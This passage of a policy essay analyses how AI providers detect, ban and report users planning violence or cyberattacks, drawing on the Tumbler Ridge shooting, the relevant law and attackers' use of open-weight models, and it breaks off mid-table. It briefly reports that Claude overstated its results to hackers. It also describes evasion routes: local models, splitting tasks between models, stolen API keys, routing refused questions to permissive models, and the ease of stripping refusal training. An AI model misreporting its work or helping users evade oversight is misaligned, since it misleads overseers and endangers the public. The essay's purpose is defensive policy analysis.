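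During those ten days, Anthropic banned accounts "as they were identified", warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The quoted wording suggests that it didn't knowingly leave an attacker's account open for observation, and nothing else in its description indicates that it did. Investigators probably spent the time finding accounts they didn't yet know about.

If accounts are banned one by one, the first ban warns the rest of the group. Waiting to ban them all together might have revealed more of the operation, but the group was breaking into companies and government agencies, and its agents could extract a victim's data within hours. Only an enormous gain would have justified ten days of quiet observation while that harm continued.

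The logs of such an operation are also an imperfect measure of the harm. Claude frequently overstated its results to the hackers, and sometimes reported stolen credentials that didn't work. An investigator who believed these reports would overestimate *c* and ban too early.

To measure how long providers wait, outsiders would need the dates of the first flag, the ban and the referral in each case. Publishing these dates months later would reveal little to attackers.

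### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mint, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the user had described gun violence over several days, and that some employees thought this might lead to real violence and wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

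OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 20 other people were injured, according to *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), a report on the lawsuits in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea.

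She had also opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed it, and the company found the account only after her name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

Under the decision rule, this was close to the worst combination. The ban told the user that OpenAI had noticed her, but it didn't alert anyone who could have visited her. OpenAI also didn't get the benefits of watching her, because it didn't know that the second account was hers. The police would have had almost eight months to act on a referral, compared with less than three hours on the morning of the Florida State shooting.

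It is less clear whether they would have prevented the attack. The province asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" could have prevented it, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That depends on what officers would have found in June and what they could lawfully have done about a young person who had described violence to a chatbot. The chats would help answer this, but OpenAI has refused to show them to the province.

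O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible over the previous several months and would have reported the June account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI adopted the new criteria before February 10, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned, and this one would have qualified. Rereading old cases after lowering a threshold takes little work, since the company has already found them. In March, the minister asked OpenAI to do this for every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

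In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to Michigan Public (2026). British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". The mother of a badly wounded 12-year-old asked why OpenAI had ignored 12 employees who, she said, wanted to contact the Canadian authorities.

She and other relatives filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco at the end of April. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that their lawyers went abroad because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars, and British Columbia's law often gives nothing to parents whose child was killed. Thirty students, teachers and other witnesses sued in September. They are seeking all of OpenAI's internal documents about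 the decision, according to Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). The premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it left mediation, The Canadian Press reports in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The province and the local school board then sued OpenAI on September 21. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that theirs was the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court. They want to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a new school.

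### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI's staff were already arguing about referrals before the Tumbler Ridge case became public. Mint describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which investigators, lawyers and others reviewed about ten cases to decide what the company should report. The investigators wanted many more referrals, while the lawyers, reportedly echoing Altman, argued for more privacy. The company argued that reporting too many users could do unintended harm, such as distressing a young person and their family with a surprise police visit.

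OpenAI reported a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting, but decided not to report a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school and had uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees know, he hasn't hurt anyone. This doesn't show that the decision was right, since most people who alarm a reviewer will never attack anybody, whatever the reviewer does. A provider also seldom gets better evidence than the map and the pictures that a fantasy has some connection to the real world.

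The threshold for referring a user to the police should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose preventing a massacre does 200 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm, and the police would prevent half of the attacks referred to them. A referral is then worthwhile if the chance that the user will attack is above about 1%. The threshold will be higher for somebody who values privacy more, or who expects a visit to involve armed officers rather than a quiet conversation. But waiting until an attack looks imminent is justified only if the estimated harm of a needless visit is very high.

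Requiring a threat to be imminent also makes an attack harder to stop, because reviewers can be surer as it gets closer but the police have less time to act. A credible threat that may be months away could go to a local threat-assessment team of police and mental-health workers to look into that week. OpenAI has moved some way towards this by no longer requiring a stated target and time, although its policy still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, defended its original decision on Tumbler Ridge before a British public inquiry in November 2026 but said the process had improved since, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

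The number of referrals has risen. The Wall Street Journal's sources put the earlier number at about 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number.

Some of this increase must come from the looser criteria, but it's hard to tell how much. The older figure comes from unnamed insiders and the newer one from OpenAI, and they may not count the same things. The number of users and the detectors have also changed. If OpenAI did reread a year of flagged messages, as Canada asked, some of the 200 could be old cases. Public attention has presumably made reviewers more cautious. The company gave no figures for earlier quarters and didn't break the total down by country, type of threat or outcome.

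OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to news reports of two cases. One involves a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. A judge has yet to rule on what the farmer intended, and his lawyer denies his guilt. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he must have been arrested around June 20. OpenAI therefore made this referral before the third quarter began, so the case can't be one of the 200.

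His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because an alarming sentence can look quite different if the chatbot had just suggested it as the next line of a story.

OpenAI has promised a report every six months from early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led to a visit, how many of those visits revealed real preparations, and how many of the people OpenAI decided not to refer were later arrested for violence.

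### What the law permits

American law lets a company go to the police in an emergency but generally doesn't require it to. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a provider may give the authorities the contents of a customer's communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote storage, and courts have yet to settle how it applies to chatbots. OpenAI's policy on emergency requests, however, uses nearly the same test.

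This may partly explain why companies insist on imminence. A threat that could be carried out next year is hard to describe as an emergency that can't wait for a warrant. But the wording has been more flexible since 2002, when Congress removed the requirement that the danger be "immediate". A company that honestly believes a user is preparing to kill people can reasonably argue that waiting is unsafe, even if it doesn't know when the attack would happen.

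Canada's privacy law for businesses has a similar exception for emergencies. It also lets a company give the authorities information on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime about to be committed. In the letter, O'Leary attributes the June decision to OpenAI's own threshold and mentions no legal obstacle.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further, requiring hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act covers services that store what users provide, and it is debatable whether that includes private conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI already publishes transparency reports under the Act.

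If a company watches an account on behalf of the police, a judge may exclude what it finds. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, but a company that searches as the government's agent is subject to the same limits. Courts look mainly at whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had purposes of its own. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee who had earned money as a drug informant opened a suspicious piece of luggage, hoping for another reward. An appeals court treated this as a government search.

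Providers that monitor for their own reasons are fairly unlikely to be treated as government agents. American courts have generally held that email companies scanning for images of child abuse are not government agents, even though the law requires them to report what they find. A company that watches a suspected attacker for ten days to protect its service and the public is in a similar position. If an FBI agent asks the company to keep the account open and send each day's conversations, the company is probably acting for the government, and the agent should get a court order first.

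Appeals courts also disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has matched to a known image but no employee has viewed. Having a person read a conversation before the company refers it therefore makes the evidence harder to challenge in court, and also removes many false flags.

### Liability for knowing and doing nothing

American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from a third person. The main claim against OpenAI relies on an exception that California's Supreme Court made in 1976. A student at Berkeley had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. The court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger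 to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person.

No court has applied this duty to an AI company. The families can argue that OpenAI resembles the psychologist because it heard the threat in confidence, employed people to judge it and could easily have warned someone. OpenAI can reply that a therapist has examined the patient and is trained to assess the danger, while a company has only some text from one of its hundreds of millions of users. The same court limited the duty in 1980, when it held that a county had no obligation to warn a whole neighbourhood about a released offender who had threatened to kill some unspecified child. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on how specific the Tumbler Ridge messages were.

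The suits also make other claims. Sharma lists eight claims in the province's complaint, including that OpenAI negligently supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned, and that it publicly committed to detecting and referring threats but then did so carelessly. To prove the first, the plaintiffs will have to answer OpenAI's statement that it didn't know about the second account. To prove the second, they may have to show that somebody relied on the company's promises. OpenAI has not yet responded on the merits in any of the cases and wants to argue them in British Columbia.

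In another suit, described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman says she reported her stalker's use of ChatGPT to OpenAI and that the company called her notice "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony charges over bomb threats and an assault. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had evidence from a victim as well as from the chats, and leaving an account open is hardest to defend in such a case.

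Liability gives companies a reason to act on the threats they find, but it could also discourage them from looking. If a company can lose in court because an employee read a threat and did nothing, it can reduce that risk by employing fewer people to read threats. Courts could avoid this by holding companies responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have revealed, but judges would then have to decide what monitoring is reasonable, with very little published evidence.

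### Compulsory reports like those of banks

Legislators could require the company to report users instead of leaving the decision to its discretion. Ta Nea reports that Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants regulation and mandatory reporting. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026) sent Canadian ministers a memo, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urging the government to bring chatbots under its planned law on online harms.

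Bank regulation offers a model for choosing between acting and watching. An American bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. The bank doesn't have to close the account. Investigators sometimes ask it in writing to keep one open so that they can follow the money. They take some responsibility for the request, and the bank may refuse it.

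The strongest reason to copy this is that a company's interests can conflict with the public's. A referral may draw attention to what the chatbot said, and Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the witnesses' lawsuits accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety. A duty to report would remove that consideration, and legal protection would remove the fear of being sued for an honest mistake. A central office could also combine reports. If one provider reports a stated plan and a chemical supplier reports a strange order, the office could notice that both concern the same person, which nobody is in a position to do now.

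The main objection is the volume of reports. American banks and other financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, the police followed up a median of about 4% of them. The banks have an interest in lighter rules, and a report can be useful years later without anyone contacting the bank. Still, a firm that is penalized only for reporting too little will report nearly everything.

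YouTube made the same argument to the Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in England in 2024. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that YouTube's head of UK public policy said the police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. The inquiry's barrister was sceptical. Hate speech is also much broader than threats to kill, so YouTube's experience isn't evidence against a narrow duty to report.

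The number of names the police receive depends mostly on when the duty to report begins. In the earlier invented example of a billion users, the police would receive about a million names if the law required a report for every first flag, but only 180 if it required reports after the third stage of checking. Of those 180 people, 80 would be dangerous.

Privacy is a harder objection to answer. A bank report describes transactions, but people tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and worst thoughts. If they expect the police to read what they write, some people who need help will stop confiding in chatbots, and so will some attackers, which would lower *d*. Defenders of a duty to report can reply that companies already make referrals at their own discretion, under criteria that users can't see. A law could at least state the criteria, limit how long the police keep a report that leads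 nowhere, and give people a way to correct it.

Users will need a way to appeal, because companies make mistakes about them. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received about 35,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,000, or 3%. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since many banned users never appeal and the company is reviewing its own decisions. Unlike banned users, people whom a provider has secretly reported to the police can't appeal, because they don't know about the report.

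A narrow legal duty to report would be better than either leaving the decision to companies, as now, or copying the banking rules. Companies would have to report within a day or two of a trained reviewer concluding that a user posed a credible danger to someone's life, and the law would protect honest reports from lawsuits. The duty has to depend on the reviewer's conclusion, because a law that only required companies to report whatever met their own threshold would have changed nothing in June 2025, when OpenAI's leaders decided that the Tumbler Ridge account didn't meet theirs.

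## Adjusting for attackers who run their own models

A legal duty to report covers only what a company has seen. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company receives his questions, so *d* is zero for him. How much this matters depends on how many attackers use local models and how much useful help they give up by doing so.

### What a local model takes away

Without a provider there is no record of the conversation, and therefore no flag, ban or referral. Attackers who run their own models can also avoid later corrections. A hosted model's provider can strengthen a detector the day after someone finds a way around it, or retire the model. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, a researcher who had been using it to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals moved to a different model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version,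 but anybody who has the old one can keep it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model with open weights irreversible, because people can copy it and run it where nobody can monitor them.

Refusals offer little protection. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but users can undo that training by changing the model's parameters, which AISI reports is often easy. Some open-weight models also refuse very little even without changes. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that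 GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

These tests didn't cover concealment. Most questions about staying unnoticed have an innocent version, so refusals probably never blocked much of this advice, even on hosted models. When attackers run their own models, losing the record of their questions hurts defenders more than losing the refusals.

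### What the attacker still leaves behind

Records of who downloaded a model are almost useless for finding a suspect, though they might support an existing suspicion. A popular model has a huge number of downloaders, nearly all of them harmless, and an attacker can also get a copy from someone else.

The hardware isn't much more revealing, because plenty of people buy powerful computers for games or video editing. If the attacker rents a server instead, the cloud company has his payment details and knows how much computing he uses, but it normally has no reason to look at what he is running.

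An attacker who runs his own model may still have the conversations on his computer, but if he works alone, the police usually seize it too late to prevent an attack. When attackers work in a group, the computer of one arrested member may reveal what the others are planning in time to stop them.

Most of the traces that expose attackers have nothing to do with AI. Attackers who run a local model still have to collect parcels and meet suppliers, and they may still boast. The formula for escape already includes these risks in *a* and *b*. An attacker with a 60% chance of escape with good advice still has a 40% chance of being caught when no provider is watching. A local model might reduce one of these risks, though, because someone who confides in it instead of a friend leaves one fewer person who could call the police. With a hosted model, the provider might be able to report them instead.

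### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Many people who use open-weight models never download them, and rely on a hosting company that can read and keep what they type.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the requests | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's service | That company | That company |
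| A server the user rents | Normally only the user | The cloud company, if it learns of the misuse |
| The user's own computer | Only the user | Nobody |

Few hosts of open-weight models publish anything like OpenAI's or Anthropic's threat reports, and many are small firms that compete on price. An assessor should assume they employ few or no investigators, so *d* is probably close to zero for their customers too. A host that receives a warrant may still have data to hand over.

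Russian military hackers appear to have accepted this kind of exposure. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which got its commands by querying Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service. The team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Hugging Face, an American company, could have examined the requests.

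Users may also be wrong about which company receives their requests. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. It says DeepSeek did something similar to some of its users. One person, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was asking Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a single target, but his request went to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with both firms and accuses them of copying its models, but it could see the requests directly.

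Some resellers of access to AI models log their customers' conversations and sell them to developers as training data. An attacker who picks an obscure host to avoid attention may therefore leave more copies of his plan than he would with OpenAI. These copies are unlikely to stop him, because the buyers aren't looking for criminals.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones in overall ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculated the lag from scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In mid-2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The lag has ranged from nearly ten months, around the end of 2024, to just over two.

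The lag in hacking is longer. The research group Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months in an October 2026 finding listed in *Open-weight models*. AISI estimated in July that it was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most models released in 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier.

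AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so neither figure measures how well a model stays hidden. An open-weight model could be seven months behind at breaking in, but much less or much more than that behind at breaking in undetected.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public tests. Attackers' problems aren't on any public test, so the longer gap may better indicate how much help they lose by running their own models.

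### What the models run on

The strongest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a size of 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Even compressed to half a byte each, those parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top graphics card for home use has 32 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 44 of them. A server with eight of the best data-centre chips can hold the model, but it costs several hundred thousand dollars. States and some criminal groups can afford one, but a lone attacker would have to rent one.

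Home computers can run much smaller models, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer now has roughly what the leading companies offered in late 2025. The lag is therefore about three months for an attacker with a server and up to a year for one with a home computer.

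### Which kinds of help need the best models

The gap protects the public only on tasks that older models can't do. It offers almost no protection when attackers want general advice on concealment, since a model from 2024 or a detective novel could explain why they shouldn't boast.

Tailored plans need a better model, but perhaps not a current one. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people with Claude 4 models wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people who had only the internet. Those models came out in May 2025, so by Epoch AI's rule, home computers could run models of similar general ability by about May 2026. Small models hold fewer facts, so they are probably worse at specialist biology than their overall scores suggest. But a small model may notice contradictions in a plan nearly as well as a large one, because that takes few specialist facts.

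A local model puts attackers at the greatest disadvantage in hard technical work, though even there the newest models aren't always necessary. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that automated its evasion of security software, did so without Anthropic's most capable models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

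An attacker therefore needs a hosted model mainly for work that only the latest models can do, and only until open-weight models catch up. A thief who wants money this week won't wait six months for that to happen, but someone planning an attack over two years can start with the parts he can already do and download a better model when he needs it.

The published lags also don't account for how often hosted models won't help. Anthropic's classifiers kept the bird-flu researcher from using its stronger models for this work, so he did all of it on two of its weakest. GLM-5.2 would very likely have been more useful to him, despite being months behind the best closed models. For subjects that providers block effectively, an open-weight model may be the best help an attacker can get. In that case, the lag gives him no reason to expose himself by using a hosted model.

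Attackers can also divide the work, asking a hosted model the technical questions and using a local one for anything that would reveal their purpose. The provider then sees less, so *d* should be lower than for a user who relies on the hosted model alone. How much lower depends on how much the technical requests reveal. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who had Claude write software for suppressing air defences and connected it to a model he ran on an internal network. The division didn't hide much, because the software he asked for ranked radar sites and missile batteries as targets, and at one point he set the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. An attacker asking for help with an ordinary-looking spreadsheet would have been much harder to recognize.

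### Attackers known to have used open-weight models

The clearest case of local use is a surveillance system in Mali. A consultant used Claude to build it for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The finished system runs entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted his design work but did not affect the system, which was already in use.

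The Chinese defence researcher is a second case. A third is the covert influence programme for which a Chinese official asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. OpenAI says the programme ran the models DeepSeek and Qwen locally, though its only source for this is the official.

All three cases involve states or people working for them, and they may have used local models for reasons other than hiding from an AI company. An intelligence service, for example, has reason to keep intercepted calls in its own building. Price is another reason to choose open weights, for criminals as well as states. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks and may cost up to 50 times less.

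The best evidence of individuals running their own models concerns child abuse offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, warned in 2023 that offenders were making such images with freely available image generators on their own computers, where nobody could detect it. Image generators have long run well on home computers, and hosted ones block this material, so the offenders gave up little by running their own.

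Other cases are weaker evidence that attackers run their own models. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used a local open-weight model to write its attack code. It was a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it shows that the method is feasible but not that criminals use it. Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google's investigators found it relied on commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, so its customers did not have the privacy they were paying for.

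Many criminals would apparently rather steal access to a hosted model than run their own. Anthropic describes a French-speaking political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to make harmful images with its hosted AI service. Stolen access is free and hides the user's name. Its use also suggests that these people valued the better models enough to risk having a provider read their requests.

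Attackers commonly combine several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the attackers OpenAI caught typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model could have been local or hosted, and the difference greatly affects *d*.

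The documented moves that attackers make after bans are mostly to other hosted models or new accounts. OpenAI says an influence operation it disrupted in 2024 was linked to the same people as one that Anthropic later found on Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists, some of them at military institutes, access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. His software included a test that failed if one of those questions reached Claude.

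None of these reports shows an attacker switching from a hosted service to a local model because of a ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring, which is plausible but still conjecture.

### Why the shortage of cases tells us little

We would expect few documented cases even if local use were common. The three state cases came to light because someone involved also used a hosted model. An attacker who used only local models would not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records, or among the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.

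Suppose each attacker who uses only local models has a 1% chance of becoming publicly known as such. If there are ten of them, there is a 90% chance that we hear of none. If there are 50, the chance is still 61%. Hearing of none is therefore weak evidence, favouring ten attackers over 50 by only about 1.5 to 1.

The lack of known cases involving local models is more informative about people who have carried out violent attacks, because the police normally search their computers afterwards. In the cases described earlier, from the Las Vegas explosion to the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, the chats that became public were with ChatGPT. Journalists are more likely to report a famous product, and some devices stay locked, but if local models were common among such attackers, a few cases should have reached court by now. An assessor can reasonably assume that nearly all impulsive attackers who use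 AI use hosted models. For patient individuals and states, the public record is consistent with almost any share.

### Whether monitoring catches only the careless

Critics of monitoring can argue that it catches only people who don't think about being monitored. A careful attacker will use a local model, so the provider ends up reading everyone's conversations to catch people who would have been caught anyway.

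The last step of this argument is the weakest. Schuurman and colleagues' sample showed that carelessness often goes unpunished. When a provider notices a careless attacker, it may be the only one that does. Darren Zhou, who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend, was not trying to hide anything from OpenAI.

The critics have a stronger case where a few careful people account for most of the danger. In Righetti's model, about three quarters of the risk of an engineered epidemic comes from people with PhDs in laboratory biology. If even a modest share of the dangerous ones use only local models for their planning, monitoring misses much of the risk it is meant to detect.

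Defenders of monitoring also argue that it hinders even attackers who avoid hosted models out of fear of detection, because they give up the best help. ISIS-K has warned its supporters against sharing sensitive information with chatbots, which suggests that this fear is real.

Whether fear of monitoring helps the public depends on how much help the attacker gives up by switching to a local model. Suppose advice from the best hosted model would raise his chance of escape from 50% to 60%, and advice from a local model would raise it to 58%. If the provider would have stopped 14% of such attackers, he would escape about 52% of the time with the hosted model. If fear of monitoring drives him to a local model, he would escape 58% of the time. The public would have been better off if he had never heard of the monitoring, unless the provider would have stopped fewer than about 3% of such attackers.

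The result can be the opposite for hard technical work. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of building his weapon with a hosted model and a 12% chance with a local one. Scaring him into using the local model cuts his chance by 40%, so the provider would have to stop more than 40% of such attackers to do better by monitoring them. Fear of monitoring is therefore useful against people who need the best models but harmful with people who only want advice on hiding. As open-weight models improve, it will be harmful with more attackers.

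This gives providers some reason to be discreet about individual referrals, since a few attackers may go elsewhere each time one is reported in the news. It doesn't justify keeping the general policy secret, because ordinary users have a right to know it.

Convenience probably affects the choice of model more than fear of detection does. Setting up a local model still takes some effort, and someone in a rage will use the app already on their phone. But phones have begun to run small models for tasks such as summarizing messages. If a phone's standard assistant comes to answer most questions without contacting a server, providers will no longer see most of what careless users ask. An assessor should therefore revise *h*, the share who use hosted models, as products change, even if attackers don't become more careful.

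### What open weights are good for

Running a model on one's own computer gives other users the same privacy it gives attackers. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to another company, and a journalist can work through a leaked file without creating a copy that a court might demand. A dissident in a country with a surveillance system like Mali's has more reason than most to keep his questions on his own computer. If Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers had run the models themselves, their data would not have been forwarded to Claude.

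Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. AISI adds that users can adapt these models to particular tasks and rely on them to stay the same, because no developer can alter or withdraw a copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires direct access to a model's parameters.

These uses are far more common than attacks. A ban on open weights would certainly burden a great many people, and it would deny attackers help that they can mostly get elsewhere, at least for concealment. The argument for restricting a release is much stronger when a model has a rare and dangerous technical ability.

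### What governments and companies could do

A developer can test a model before releasing it and keep the parameters private if the model is too dangerous. That decision has to come before release, because a release can't be undone. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements unless it considers them a systemic risk, in which case their developers must assess and reduce serious dangers. But one developer's restraint achieves little if another releases a similar model a few months later, and the strongest open-weight models come from China.

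Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is harder to reverse than training it to refuse. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK institute filtered biological-weapons material from the data for a small model, and the model resisted considerable efforts to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such information when a user supplied it. Filtering can't do much about concealment, because the relevant knowledge is spread through newspapers, court reports and crime fiction, and a model trained without any of these would be of little use.

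Governments could require companies that host open-weight models to monitor for serious threats and report them, as the narrow duty proposed earlier would require of OpenAI or Anthropic. This would cover the many users of these models who will never run one themselves. But small hosts would struggle with the cost, and some attackers would move to hosts abroad.

Cloud companies could also check who rents their most powerful servers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so a rule aimed at training would miss most attackers. Identity checks on ordinary rentals would give police a useful record, but they wouldn't reveal what anyone asked the model. They also wouldn't affect people who run models on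 a good computer at home.

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare before other people can get the same abilities without the safeguards. A software company with early access to the best closed models can use those months to look for flaws in its own software. Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that the company should also deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

None of these measures will reveal the plans of someone who already has a capable model on his own computer. The best checks on him don't depend on AI. EU law requires sellers of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and a DNA manufacturer can refuse an order no matter which model helped write it. Such checks work best against attackers who need unusual materials, but they don't help against a hacker who buys no materials or a man who already owns a gun.

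## Combining the effects into one estimate

The estimate combines four quantities. An attacker's chance of escape is *a* without AI and *b* with its advice. The chance that a provider's monitoring stops an attacker who would otherwise have escaped is *d*, and the share of attackers who use hosted models is *h*. Numbers below without a named source are invented to show how these quantities interact, and they don't measure the danger of any real model.

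### The break-even point

A hosted model helps an attacker escape only if *b* × (1 − *d*) is larger than *a*. The two are equal when

*d* = 1 − *a* / *b*

Righetti puts the operational success rate for people without a biology PhD at 26%. If AI advice raised it to 40%, cancelling the benefit would require providers to stop 35% of the novices who would otherwise escape (1 − 0.26 / 0.40). He puts the rate for PhDs at 65%. If advice raised that to 70%, the break-even point would be 7%, because there would be little benefit to cancel.

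Righetti's rates also include failures unrelated to getting caught, such as a contaminated culture. These failures don't necessarily change the break-even point, because it depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Suppose half of the novices who stay unnoticed then fail for practical reasons. Their chance of staying unnoticed is 52% without advice and 80% with it, and the break-even point is still 35%. But the advice would then have to improve concealment by 28 percentage points, and no published trial supports an effect that large. An estimate that uses 40% should therefore treat part of the improvement as practical help.

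### Adding technical help

In Righetti's AI scenario, the share of science graduates who could make a virus rises from 1% to 11%. Without AI, a novice's chance of getting through both the laboratory and the operation is 0.26% (0.01 × 0.26). With AI, it is 4.4% (0.11 × 0.40), or 17 times as high. To bring it back to 0.26%, providers would have to stop 94% of the novices who would otherwise succeed.

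The table gives the break-even points with and without technical help. For PhDs, it uses Righetti's assumption that AI would double laboratory success from 20% to 40%. The last column gives the success rate that each of the four steps in *d* (flagging, review, referral and police action) would need if all four rates were equal.

| Attacker and type of help | Increase in chance of success | Break-even value of *d* | Rate needed at each step |
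|---|---|---|---|
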